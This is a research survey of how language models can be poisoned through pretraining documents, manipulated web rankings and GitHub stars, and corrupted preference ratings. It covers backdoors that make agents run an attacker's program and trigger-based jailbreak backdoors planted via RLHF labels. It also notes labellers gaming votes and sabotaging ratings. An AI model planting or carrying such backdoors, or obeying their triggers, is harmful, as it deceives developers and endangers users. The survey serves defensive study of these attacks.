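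Damage to a model's general quality seems to depend on the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on data with varying shares of poison and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. This is a different use of perplexity from Souly and colleagues', as it measures how badly the model predicts ordinary writing. The increase Δ approximately followed

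Δ ≈ C · ε^a

where ε is the poison share and C and a are constants fitted to the runs. Halder and colleagues prove that in a standard smooth model a would generally equal 2, so that halving the poison would quarter the damage. Their measured values weren't whole numbers, and they changed with model size and the length of training. A power law of this kind still means that a few hundred documents would do less and less general damage as the collection grows. Every clean document helps the model predict ordinary text, whereas hardly any of them affects what it does after a rare trigger.

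Medical misinformation falls somewhere between a false preference and general damage. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced some of the text in The Pile, a popular training dataset, with false medical claims. According to NYU Langone, replacing as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm. That is a smaller share than in Souly and colleagues' smallest model and a larger one than in their largest, but a percentage alone doesn't show whether a larger dataset would have needed more false articles. The paper proposes checking a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical concepts, which could catch a false answer without anyone having to find the documents that caused it.

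### Whether later training removes the poison

Developers train a pretrained model further before releasing it as a chatbot, so a backdoor matters mainly if it survives that training. Zhang and colleagues trained their poisoned models on example answers and then on people's choices between answers. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect when 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned. These attacks made the model write gibberish, reveal the user's prompt, or favour a product or false fact. The fourth, which was meant to make the model obey harmful requests, didn't survive. The gibberish backdoor survived even at 0.001%, or about a million tokens, which is more than twice the amount in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

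Souly and colleagues didn't try this kind of training on their gibberish models, but they did try to remove the German backdoor by training poisoned models to answer German questions in English. About 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a similar procedure brought it close to zero in Pythia. This test was easy for the defender because the new examples directly opposed the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does may have no such examples. Continuing to pretrain Pythia on ordinary clean text weakened the backdoor only slowly.

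Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of the planted preference. They report a decline from about 40% in the smallest model to under 15% in the two largest, but those figures apply only to the runs with 0.1% poison. At the lower doses, the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept 18% and 21%. The remaining shifts in the two largest models ranged from 0.9 to 3.3 points, and some of that could be noise because there were only 20 test questions per pair of names.

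Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend for a much more dangerous backdoor. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, then trained them on clean data to work as agents that carry out tasks by typing computer commands. The backdoor made an agent download and run an attacker's program when a certain kind of file path appeared in a request. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the smallest model produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 13% of test requests, the middle one for 52% and the largest for 93%. The largest model produced it in about half of all attempts.

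The later clean training didn't remove the backdoor. In the largest model, the 32-attempt rate was 92% after the first stage of that training and 93% after the last. Before that training, the rate averaged 30% because the model hadn't yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could have missed most of the problem.

It isn't clear why model size had opposite effects in the two studies. Hu and colleagues think larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. They also found that documents stating the planted rule as a fact worked far better than imitation conversations, perhaps because clean conversations overwrite models' habits of replying in a certain way more easily than they overwrite a claim the models have learned. But the preferences that Graf and colleagues planted still faded when they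 removed the conversation labels from the planted text, so the format can't be the whole explanation.

### Whether the finding has held

Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents in five runs, with at least one at each model size, and the backdoor never worked. Their documents averaged only about 200 tokens, against 1,680 in Souly and colleagues' study, so the 250 documents contained roughly an eighth as much text. The behaviour was also harder to teach and had to survive much more training. Because of these differences, the result should not be read as a failed replication.

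Runs with more documents don't give a consistent threshold either. With a rare string of characters as the trigger and 2,500 documents, which together contain slightly more text than Souly and colleagues' 250, the largest model produced the malicious command for 1.4% of requests in 32 attempts. With 50,000 documents and the same kind of trigger, the rates were 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share of the training data predicts that pattern. Each figure comes from a single run, and results vary between runs. Even at 0.1% poison, three runs of the largest model with this trigger ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

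The finding that a backdoor needs a roughly constant number of documents has held for the simple backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested. But 250 documents is not a general threshold for harmful behaviour, since the 93% result took about 500,000. Hu and colleagues didn't run enough repetitions at fixed document counts to establish whether a dangerous backdoor also needs a roughly constant, though larger, number.

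There also appears to be no published test on a model with more than 13 billion weights. In a collection of 10 trillion tokens, Souly and colleagues' 250 documents would make up about 0.000004% of the text, roughly a fortieth of the lowest share that worked in their tests. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern continues in larger models. It also thinks an attacker's main difficulty is getting a chosen page into the training data, because someone who could guarantee one page could make it longer. This difficulty is much greater for an outsider who posts on other people's sites than for a supplier whose documents go straight into the collection.

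If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, a developer can't judge a filter only by the percentage it removes. A filter that catches 99% of poisoned documents still lets through 250 if one contributor supplies 25,000.

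## How data sources are ranked and how one party can raise its own rank

How many documents one contributor can get into a training set depends partly on how many pages a crawler takes from its site. In 2022, Common Crawl's limits ranged from 1,000 page addresses for a very low-ranked domain to 35 million for the top domains, according to *Common Crawl* (Nagel, 2023), a talk by one of its engineers. People also use rankings to decide which code repositories to rely on and which websites to treat as safe. All these rankings are based on signals a computer can measure, such as links, visits or stars, so anyone who can fake these signals cheaply can raise their own rank.

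### Links

Common Crawl has used a measure called harmonic centrality to choose what to collect since 2017. A site scores highly if many other sites can reach it through few links. Boldi and Vigna (2013), in *Axioms for Centrality*, define the harmonic centrality of a site x as

H(x) = Σ 1 / d(y, x)

where the sum runs over every other site y, and d(y, x) is the number of links on the shortest path from y to x. A site with no path to x adds nothing. If 10 sites link directly to x, 100 are two links away and 1,000 are three links away, x scores 10 + 50 + 333 = 393. Only incoming paths count, so owners can't raise a site's score by linking to other people's pages.

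Common Crawl calculates the score for whole domains. It is more likely to include a domain with a higher score in a crawl, and it fetches more of that domain's pages (Baack 2024, *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*). The crawler also prioritizes addresses that are new or that it hasn't visited for a while.

A site needs links from other sites to rise, and one may be enough. If a site h links to x, any site that can reach h in d links can reach x in at most d + 1, which is never more than 2d, so x scores at least half as much as h. Fifty links from sites that nobody links to would add only 50 points, and the top domain in one worldwide crawl scored about 10 million. Many sites have a link from a well-connected site and their scores are close together, so half the score doesn't mean half the rank. Still, Burns (2026), in *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's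 Web Graph Data*, tells marketers that a single link from the web's core could help a site more than dozens from isolated sites. Burns, who works for Common Crawl, also describes a free tool that marketers use to track the centrality of about 18 million domains.

When Common Crawl (2017) published its first ranking of this kind, it said that spam had less influence on the ranking. *BUbiNG* (Boldi, Marino and colleagues, 2016) had compared harmonic centrality with a simple count of linking sites and with PageRank, which gives a link more weight if the page it comes from also scores highly. The paper listed the top ten sites by each measure in three crawls of about a billion pages. Most of the top sites by the other two measures were spam or service sites, while the harmonic centrality lists included more news organisations and government departments. But the same postcode site came first by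 all three measures in the British crawl. A top-ten list is also a limited test, since a spammer can get pages into a crawl without ranking near the top.

In October 2017, a few months after the change, Common Crawl's crawler ran into a cluster of spam domains and fetched 56 million pages, 1.5% of that crawl, from 70,000 of them. Nagel says Common Crawl responded by limiting the number of subdomains it visits per domain and by looking for low-ranking domains with unusually many subdomains or outgoing links. Staff also intervene by hand when the crawler gets stuck.

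A contributor with many ordinary-looking domains is harder to catch. Under the 2022 limits, a domain new to the crawler could supply up to 1,000 addresses, so a thousand such domains could supply a million, even if none ranked well.

### Resisting spam and finding good text

A signal that is hard to fake can still be a poor guide to which pages are worth collecting. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, tested centrality on about three million pages that Common Crawl had saved from 532,628 hosts. A host is a site's full name, so subdomains of one domain count as separate hosts. Ten classifiers scored each page, six for its quality as training text and four for its topic. Ostendorff then simulated crawlers that could fetch only 10% of the pages.

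A crawler that visited hosts in order of harmonic centrality found 0.7 to 1.8 times as many high-quality pages as one that visited them in random order, depending on the classifier used to judge quality. A hypothetical crawler that knew each host's share of high-quality pages in advance found 4.0 to 8.0 times as many.

"High-quality" here means only that a classifier gave the page a high score, and the classifiers have biases. One classifier, DCLM, gave non-English hosts a median score of 0.29 and English hosts 0.0005, which can hardly reflect the quality of their writing. Centrality also varies with language, which helps explain why it did worse than random order for that classifier. However, *Craw4LLM*, an earlier study that Ostendorff cites, got a similar result by measuring how well models performed after training on the chosen pages. Models reached 69.5% of the oracle's performance when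 the crawler fetched the most-linked pages first, 78.1% when it fetched pages in random order, and 95.3% when it used a classifier to choose them.

Classifiers are better at finding text that resembles good training data, but the author controls all the text they score. A contributor who wants a high score has to fake only the style, which today's chatbots can easily do.

Ostendorff suggests fetching three pages from each host, scoring them with a classifier, and then fetching the rest from the hosts that scored best. In simulations, this found up to 7.8 times as many good pages per fetch as crawling every host to the same shallow depth. The method works because pages on the same host tend to get similar scores. Differences between hosts accounted for 43% to 62% of the variation. But none of the site owners knew about the test. If a real crawler used this rule, an owner who wrote pages to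 suit the classifier would have more pages crawled, and more of them would pass the later quality filter.

A crawler could require a site to do well on both centrality and quality, which would be harder to fake, but it would then miss good pages on poorly connected sites. Ostendorff estimates that Common Crawl already missed 58 million high-quality pages that it had discovered but didn't fetch in one 2024 crawl, assuming that the unfetched pages on each host were as good as the fetched ones.

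### Website traffic

Traffic lists rank websites by how many people visit them. Alexa, a company owned by Amazon, published a list of the top million sites until 2023. *TRANCO* (Le Pochat, Van Goethem and colleagues, 2018) found 133 papers from four leading security conferences that had used Alexa's list in the previous four years. Nineteen of them treated the listed sites as harmless, for instance by using them as examples of safe websites for a classifier.

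Alexa estimated traffic partly from a browser extension that reported the pages its users visited. Researchers sent Alexa requests that falsely reported visits to their own test domains. A single request was enough to place a site in the top million, and 12 requests took one to 370,461st. One of the domains that got onto the list didn't exist. Only about a fifth of the attempts worked, perhaps because Alexa discarded some of the data.

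One request could raise a site's rank so much because the extension's users rarely visited most of the sites on the list. Alexa warned that ranks below 100,000 weren't statistically meaningful. It had also switched, without notice, from averaging data over a longer period to using a single day's data. After that, about half the list changed every day.

Raising some sites also pushes others off a list. The researchers looked at companies that track people by identifying their browsers, and at studies that had searched Alexa's list for such tracking. Moving 7,032 domains up the list would have been enough to push every site using one of these companies' scripts out of the top million, and moving 24 would have been enough to push them out of the top 1,000.

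### How Tranco combines traffic lists

The researchers' remedy was Tranco, a free ranking that combines several lists over 30 days. A site's score is the sum of its reciprocal ranks:

score = Σ 1 / r

where r is the site's rank in one list on one day, and the sum covers every list and every day. Days when a site is missing from a list add nothing.

The original Tranco combined four lists over 30 days, for a total of 120 daily rankings. A site that ranked 1,000th in one list on one day and appeared nowhere else scored 1/1,000, or 0.001. A site that ranked 120,000th in every list every day got the same score, since 120 × 1/120,000 is also 0.001. A single day's success was therefore worth much less than in Alexa's list, but it could still count for a lot if the rank was high enough. First place in one list for one day scored as much as 120th place in all four lists for all 30 days.

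To enter Tranco's top million on October 31, 2018, a site that appeared in only one of the lists Tranco combines needed to rank at least 11,091st in that list for one day, or 332,778th for 30 days. To enter the top 100,000, it needed to rank at least 982nd for one day, or 29,479th for 30 days.

Getting a site into Tranco's top million seems to have taken fairly little effort or money, judging by figures from Le Pochat and colleagues, although they conclude that it takes massive or prolonged manipulation. They estimated that about 1,000 page views a day would put a site 10,000th on Alexa, which would have been enough for Tranco's top million. A script could send that many requests in minutes. They also tested Alexa's paid tracking service, which cost $19.99 a month. With false visits, their test site stayed in Alexa's top 100,000 on 48 of 52 days. That would also have been more than enough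 for Tranco's top million.

A manipulator could also have targeted just one of the four lists. A rank of 40,000 in all four gives a site the same score as a rank of 10,000 in only one, so it made sense to concentrate on whichever list was easiest to manipulate. Tranco has an optional setting that removes sites found on no more than one or a few lists.

Tranco has since replaced some of its sources. Quantcast's list ended in 2020 and Alexa's in 2023. Tranco's *Methodology* now lists five sources, three of which rely on DNS, the system that finds the internet address for a domain name.

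| List | What it measures | What someone would have to fake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chrome User Experience Report (Google) | Visits by Chrome users who share their data | Visits from many Chrome users |
| Cloudflare Radar | Estimated number of people behind look-ups sent to Cloudflare's DNS service | Look-ups that seem to come from many people |
| Farsight | Look-ups that participating networks can't answer from memory | Look-ups from inside those networks |
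| Majestic | Number of address blocks, each with 256 internet addresses, that host a linking site | Links from sites hosted in many places |
| Cisco Umbrella | Number of internet addresses that look up the domain through Cisco's DNS service | Look-ups from many addresses |

With five lists, ranking 1,000th once is worth the same as ranking 150,000th on all five throughout. Google's list is probably the hardest to manipulate because it draws on a much larger group of users than Alexa's extension did. But Majestic and Umbrella still use the same measures as in 2018, when researchers manipulated both. Look-ups from about a thousand addresses put a test domain around 200,000th on Umbrella's list. About $500 of paid links got a site onto Majestic's list, where it stayed for more than two months after the payments stopped. Both companies may be better at filtering out false activity now.

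Google and Cloudflare mostly publish ranges instead of exact ranks, which gives a site another way to raise its Tranco rank. Tranco treats every site in a range as ranking at the geometric mean of the two ends. In Google's list, sites between 500,000th and 1 millionth count as about 707,000th, and those between 100,000th and 500,000th count as about 224,000th. A site just outside the top 500,000 could therefore more than triple its score from that list with a few extra visits, while the same visits would not change the score of a site in the middle of a range.

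More than 600 academic publications have used or cited the combined ranking, as Le Pochat, Van Goethem and colleagues report on the project's website, *Tranco*. A few false entries in a million hardly matter for a study of average web security, but they matter much more to someone who treats every listed site as safe. In 2018, the security service Quad9 was using Majestic's list to decide which sites never to block, and that list contained 2,162 domains that Google had flagged as harmful.

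### Stars, downloads and upvotes

GitHub, the main site for sharing open-source code, lets users give a star to repositories they like. Each fake star requires an account, and sellers offer stars in batches, usually of 50 or 100. Some users trade stars with each other, and some companies offer gifts in exchange for stars.

In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (2024), He, Kapravelos and colleagues searched GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024 for two suspicious patterns. Some accounts starred one repository and did almost nothing else. Others belonged to groups that repeatedly starred the same repositories within short periods, as a seller's accounts would when filling orders. The researchers found about 6.0 million suspected fake stars and 18,617 repositories that seemed to have fake-star campaigns.

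The detector found 81% of the repositories in an already known malware campaign. It can mistake a real person who signs up, stars one project and leaves for a fake account. It also misses small purchases of stars, because it ignores repositories with fewer than 50 suspicious stars.

The suspected fake stars made up only about 2% of the 326 million stars in the data, but they can account for nearly all of a small repository's stars. One repository had 111 stars, of which at least 109 were probably fake. It looked like a blockchain application, but its code stole cryptocurrency from anyone who ran it. Most of the fake stars promoted short-lived malicious repositories like this one. AI projects were among the most common types of repository promoted by the rest.

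Hao He and colleagues also found that fake GitHub stars attracted real attention for less than two months and then became a liability. Someone collecting code to train a model could probably avoid many malicious repositories by waiting a few months before copying newly popular ones, since malicious repositories tend to disappear quickly.

Downloads are sometimes a better sign of real use than stars, but they may be even easier to fake. If a site counts anonymous downloads, one person with a script can raise the total without creating any accounts. Real use of a specialised dataset can also be very low. Carlini and colleagues logged about 800 downloads in six months, fewer than a script would make at five a day.

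Reddit votes have influenced training data in two ways. OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages, contains the text of pages whose links were shared on Reddit and upvoted at least three times. Three accounts could therefore get a page into the collection. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, also used OpenWebText2 as its example of good writing for the classifier that selected pages from Common Crawl for The Pile. One extra page would have had little effect on the classifier, but Baack points out that Reddit's users are fairly uniform, so their shared tastes could affect which other pages were selected.

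### Sources chosen when a model answers

A chatbot with web search chooses sources each time it gets a question, so a new page can affect its answers as soon as the search finds it. The ranking that matters is usually a search engine's. Burns reports preliminary results from a marketer's study of more than 2 million citations in AI answers. The top Google result had a 46% to 48% chance of being cited, and the tenth had about a 20% chance. A page that suits the question may both rank high and get cited for that reason, so these results don't prove that rank caused the citations.

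One person can change a chatbot's answer with little effort when nothing else on the web addresses the question. Stoner, who writes about computer security, invented a world championship for the card game 6 Nimmt! and claimed to have won it. To support the claim, Stoner used a $12 domain, a press release written by a language model and one edit to the game's Wikipedia article that cited the new website. This took about 20 minutes. Several leading chatbots then named Stoner as the champion.

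Wikipedia was only repeating the press release, so the chatbots' two apparent sources were really one. Stoner chose a narrow subject with no existing information about a champion, so no accurate page could contradict the false one. Similarly, when an item has only one rater, no other ratings can offset that person's. The experiment used one question and a handful of chatbots, and it didn't measure how often chatbots would favor a false page over accurate ones.

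The Pravda network publishes near-identical articles on many websites run by one operator. If a search returns five of them, a chatbot may treat them as five sources that agree, although they all come from one contributor. Counting IP address blocks instead of domains, as Majestic does, would count sites on the same block once, but an operator can pay to host them on different blocks. A better check is whether the sites have different owners and whether each has its own evidence for the claim.

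Stoner also expects the invented title to enter the weights of future models, because developers train on Wikipedia and the edit had been on the site since early 2025. That is possible, but the demonstration didn't test it. Wikipedia's editors removed the claim within minutes of Stoner's post, but any copies already in training data would remain.

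## How ratings from users and paid labellers shape a model

People can change a model by rating its answers, even if they write none of its training text. Post-training datasets are much smaller than pretraining collections, so one person can supply a noticeable share of the ratings.

### From one choice to a changed model

In RLHF, a rater's choice between two answers affects the language model indirectly, through a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, using a copy of the model from before DPO training as the baseline. Developers use DPO to avoid the heavy computation that reinforcement learning requires, as *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) explains. A related method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), needs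 only a thumbs up or thumbs down on a single answer.

In both reward-model training and DPO, each comparison moves the model towards the rater's choice in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model currently gives to that choice. If the model gives answer A a 90% chance of beating answer B, an honest vote for A has a weight of 0.1 and a false vote for B has a weight of 0.9, so one false vote cancels nine honest ones.

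Changing a vote from A to B shifts the push on the model during training by a fixed amount, whatever the model currently predicts. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) describes a similar property of DPO and proposes removing the comparisons with the largest effect before training, or giving them less weight. However, some of those comparisons may be honest ratings on unusual subjects.

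A single rater has the most influence on rare prompts. Thousands of raters may compare answers about cooking pasta, but a question about an obscure disease may get only one rating. Reward models generalise, so ratings of similar prompts can offset a bad one, but this also spreads a lone rater's choice to related prompts that nobody rated.

Even common subjects may have only one rater per comparison. For *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) experimented on an Anthropic dataset in which the person who wrote each prompt also chose between the two answers. Developers differ widely in how they select raters and combine their judgments, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) observes that they often don't explain why.

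Adding a few more raters doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that the least consistent raters of harmful content were also the most permissive, so their errors didn't cancel out. Using only the most consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 17 prompts.

Training on tasks with checkable answers avoids preference ratings. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) says such training is essentially immune to poisoned preferences when a program does the scoring. But much professional work can't be checked this way, so AI companies pay people to write detailed marking criteria for it. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a project in which several hundred workers wrote questions, ideal answers and lists of criteria. A bad criterion could affect the score of every answer a model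 gives to that task, whereas a bad preference label directly affects one comparison.

### Poisoned preferences

Rando and Tramèr studied a malicious labeller who tries to plant a backdoor that makes the model obey any harmful request containing a trigger. The labeller writes harmful requests containing the trigger and marks the more harmful answer as better. Rando and Tramèr simulated this by altering some of the roughly 42,500 comparisons in the harmlessness part of Anthropic's dataset, then training Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights.

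Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, about 210, was enough to reduce the smaller reward model's accuracy at identifying the safer answer from 73% to 43% when the trigger was present, which means it usually preferred the harmful answer. Its accuracy without the trigger didn't fall, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem.

Corrupting the final chatbot took about ten times as many poisoned comparisons. One reason is that the language model writes new answers during reinforcement learning, and the labeller can neither choose nor rate them. The general backdoor appeared only when 5% of the comparisons, or about 2,100, were poisoned, while a backdoor limited to one harmful topic needed 3%. Both figures assume that the developer uses the same prompts in both stages and doesn't check for malicious labels.

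A second round of reinforcement learning on the dataset with 3% poisoned data also produced a general backdoor, but a weaker one than a single round on the 5% dataset did. Rando and Tramèr took this as a sign that the share of the data that is poisoned matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the model sees. But they did not vary the dataset's size, and repeating the same prompts may be less effective than adding new ones.

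Later researchers succeeded with smaller shares. *SAFER* (2025) cites a 2024 study that planted harmful backdoors through DPO by poisoning 0.5% of the preference data, and another that manipulated models by flipping 0.3% of the labels. DPO applies the labels directly to the language model, which may help explain the difference, although the studies didn't all plant the same behaviour. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes another attack, RankPoison, which flipped labels to make models write longer answers without much effect on their safety. The paper also cites a log-linear relationship between the share of poison and its effect in PoisonBench, a test covering many models. If that means the effect grows with the logarithm of the share, going from 0.1% to 1% adds about as much effect as going from 1% to 10%.

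### One user with up and down votes

A chatbot's users have less control than Rando and Tramèr's labeller, because they usually can't submit answers of their own. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues tested whether one user could still change a model's answers for everyone. Their simulated user wrote prompts that sometimes led the model to produce a false claim, then upvoted that claim and downvoted the correct answer.

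In the main experiments, the researchers used KTO to train Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights, on 200 poisoned ratings mixed with 1,800 ordinary ones. They then tested the model without the special prompts, asking it to choose between a true and a false answer, or between secure and insecure code, and also to write its own answers.

| Planted behaviour | Chose the planted answer from two options | Gave it when answering freely |
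| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief in an imaginary animal | 51–65%, up from 5% | No lasting effect |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | No lasting effect |
| Insecure computer code | 53% | 60% |

Guessing between two options would give 50%, so the 51% result means that the model had stopped favouring the true answer, not that it had learned to treat the animal as real. The code result is more worrying because the effect carried over to answers the model wrote freely. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new fact that contradicts what it has learned. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings were poisoned, only 16% of the model's free answers were false.

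The effect was also much weaker with DPO, at 11% when the model chose between two options and 5% when it answered freely. The researchers call this comparable to KTO, but the gap between the two methods is large. General ability hardly changed in any of the main experiments, so a developer who checked only ordinary benchmark scores would probably miss the attack.

As with poisoned documents, the number of poisoned ratings seemed to matter more than their share. With 100 poisoned ratings and 10,000 ordinary ones, or about 1% poisoned, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. A popular chatbot may collect far more than 10,000 ratings, and the experiment didn't test whether the pattern holds at that scale.

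The attack assumes that the developer trains directly on users' votes, keeps all of one user's votes and doesn't filter out strange conversations. Commercial services may have safeguards that outsiders can't test. Limiting how many votes each account can cast on any one subject would block a user with one account, but not someone with many.

Checking whether users are reliable is difficult too. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that developers can't give anonymous users contracts or entrance tests. It suggests showing them answers from two models, one known to be better, and using their choices to estimate their reliability. This could identify people who click at random, but a manipulator could escape detection by voting honestly on most subjects and lying about only one.

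### When raters gain by lying

Raters who mean no harm may still lie about their preferences to get the model they want. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains that when raters have different tastes that the developer can't see, ordinary preference training acts like a Borda count, a voting system in which an option earns a point for each rival that a voter ranks below it. A voter can therefore help a favourite by ranking its strongest rival last.

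A strategyproof training method would give labellers no reason to lie, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues also define a weaker standard, ε-strategyproofness, under which lying can improve a labeller's expected outcome by no more than ε.

One of their examples shows why adding up labellers' preferences isn't strategyproof. Suppose Ana cares only about warmth and Ben only about caution. The model can give answer A, which scores 0.5 on each quality, or answer B, which scores 0.75 on warmth and 0 on caution.

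| | Answer A | Answer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value to Ana | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Value to Ben | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Ana's value if she pretends to dislike caution | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after Ana's lie | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If both are honest, the method chooses A. If Ana claims to dislike caution as much as she likes warmth, it chooses B, which raises her real benefit from 0.5 to 0.75, reduces Ben's to zero and leaves the group worse off.

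Preventing such lies can reduce the group's total benefit. Suppose ten labellers each have a different favourite style, worth 1 to that person and almost nothing to the others, but all ten have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each. The second choice gives the group a total of 9.9. A method that always follows one labeller is strategyproof but gives a total of only about 1. A method that looked for compromises could do far better, but a labeller could sometimes get a personal favourite by claiming that the compromise was no good. The proof that a strategyproof method with k labellers may achieve only 1/k of the best possible benefit relies on this kind of case.

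*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies random dictatorship, which means picking a labeller at random and following that person's preferences. Every labeller has an equal chance of being picked and no reason to lie about their preferences, but in this example the method would still choose somebody's favourite over the compromise.

Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, avoids the worst of this trade-off by making extra assumptions. It estimates how much each labeller values each feature of an answer by finding the values that make their recorded choices most probable (the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE), with a margin of error. It then takes the median for each feature across labellers and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins.

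If three labellers value caution at −1, +1 and +2, the average is positive, but the first labeller can make it negative by reporting −10, while the median stays at +1. The proof assumes the model can adjust each feature independently, which isn't true in Ana and Ben's case because the warmer answer is also the less cautious one.

The median also ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose two labellers value caution at +0.1, while a third values it at −1 because constant warnings make the model useless for their work. The total is −0.8, so the group would benefit from less caution, but the median is +0.1 and the model becomes more cautious. A method that weighted preferences by strength would do better here, but it would also reward people for exaggerating.

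With d features and n comparisons per labeller, the most anyone can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(d/n), provided that the comparisons cover the range of possible policies well. Quadrupling the number of comparisons therefore halves the possible gain. With k labellers, the loss compared with the best policy is at most about

√(d/k) + k · √(d/n)

leaving out constants and a factor for how well each labeller's comparisons cover the best policy. Covering that one policy is enough here, whereas the limit on lying depends on covering every policy that a false report could produce. Because of the formula's second term, doubling the number of labellers means that each must supply four times as many comparisons to keep that part of the limit the same. The method therefore suits a small professional team better than millions of users who each vote a few times.

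The researchers conclude that their method approaches the best policy as the numbers of labellers and comparisons grow. But their proof depends on the median approaching the average, which won't happen if preferences are lopsided. If two-thirds of a million labellers value caution at +0.1 and the rest at −1, the median is still +0.1 while the average is about −0.27. In their proofs, the researchers also assume that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features, whereas a language model's reward model is a neural network that learns its own features.

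### Spam and machine-written work

Many paid labellers who submit bad work just want to finish quickly. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, ran a programme called Bulba Experts that was meant to have specialists train Google's AI. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded it with gibberish, false information and reasoning written by GPT, according to the news site Futurism's account of internal documents obtained by the business magazine *Inc.* Many of the spammers still got paid.

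In a statement to *Inc.* quoted by ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025), Scale said that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had safeguards to remove spam before customers received anything. Both accounts could be true, since Scale could have received a large amount of spam without much of it reaching Google.

Scale also kept spreadsheets that labelled workers "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating", and records of people it had banned by mistake. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that the company left these in public Google Docs, some of which anyone with the link could edit. An outsider could therefore have changed its records of which workers to trust. Scale said it was investigating and had stopped staff from sharing documents publicly.

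Machine-written work was still a problem in 2026. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that companies supplying contractors to OpenAI had dismissed several of them for using AI. Some of the projects have more than 10,000 contractors. An internal document tells reviewers to judge the overall pattern of someone's work instead of using AI-detection software, which it calls unreliable. It also tells them not to explain their suspicions, since that would help people hide their AI use.

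Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, says it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI on a task. The worker interviewed by 凤凰网 said Mercor also requires background checks and monitoring software. Other firms take screenshots at random times. But a labeller quoted in HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* said that only careless people get caught, because workers can tell a chatbot to avoid the usual signs of AI writing. The labeller thought better contracts would produce better data.

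Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham told *New Scientist* that models trained on AI output probably aren't collapsing, because even 10% human data can prevent that worst outcome. A subtler risk is that many labellers consult the same chatbot. If a hundred of them copy its choices, the developer receives a hundred judgments that look independent but come from one source.

One contractor told Cox that they deliberately sabotage their ratings, either choosing answers at random or picking the worst one, but doubted that this makes much difference when hundreds of other people are rating too. That doubt is reasonable if many people rate each prompt. Suppose honest raters choose the better answer 80% of the time. If one rater in ten clicks at random, the expected share of votes for the better answer falls to 77%, and if that rater always picks the worse answer, it falls to 72%. The better answer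 still wins on average. But if a rater who always picks the worse answer is the only person rating a prompt, the worse answer wins every time.

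## How test questions are written, checked and kept secret

In most tests of AI models, one person writes each question and its answer key. A model whose answer differs from the key loses the point, even if the key is wrong. A mistake in the key can last for years unless the test's curator checks the answers carefully or lets outsiders check them.

### From a call for questions to a finished test

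Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 very hard academic questions on subjects from abstract mathematics to the anatomy of hummingbirds. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised it with Scale AI. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) reports that nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone whose question was accepted could also be a co-author of the paper.

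Contributors tried their questions on several leading models. A short-answer question qualified only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model got it right. About 13,000 questions passed, out of more than 70,000 attempts. People with graduate degrees then reviewed each question one to three times, and the organisers and trained reviewers chose the final set in a second round. They published 2,500 questions and kept others private.

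A question writer can skew such a test with wrong answer keys, or with questions that happen to suit one model. Tung Nguyen, a computer scientist, wrote 73 of the public questions, the second-highest number, according to Texas A&M University's *Don't Panic* (2026). Replacing those 73 with any others could change a model's score by up to 2.9 points, which is more than the 1.5 points that have separated two leading models on this test. Nothing suggests that Nguyen's questions were faulty. Some contributors worked for Amazon, Cohere or Meta, which build language models, so a few people at those companies knew some of the answers in advance.

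The organisers' choice of models for the filter also affects scores. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1 started at a disadvantage because the test consists largely of questions they had already answered incorrectly. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that low scores are partly by design.

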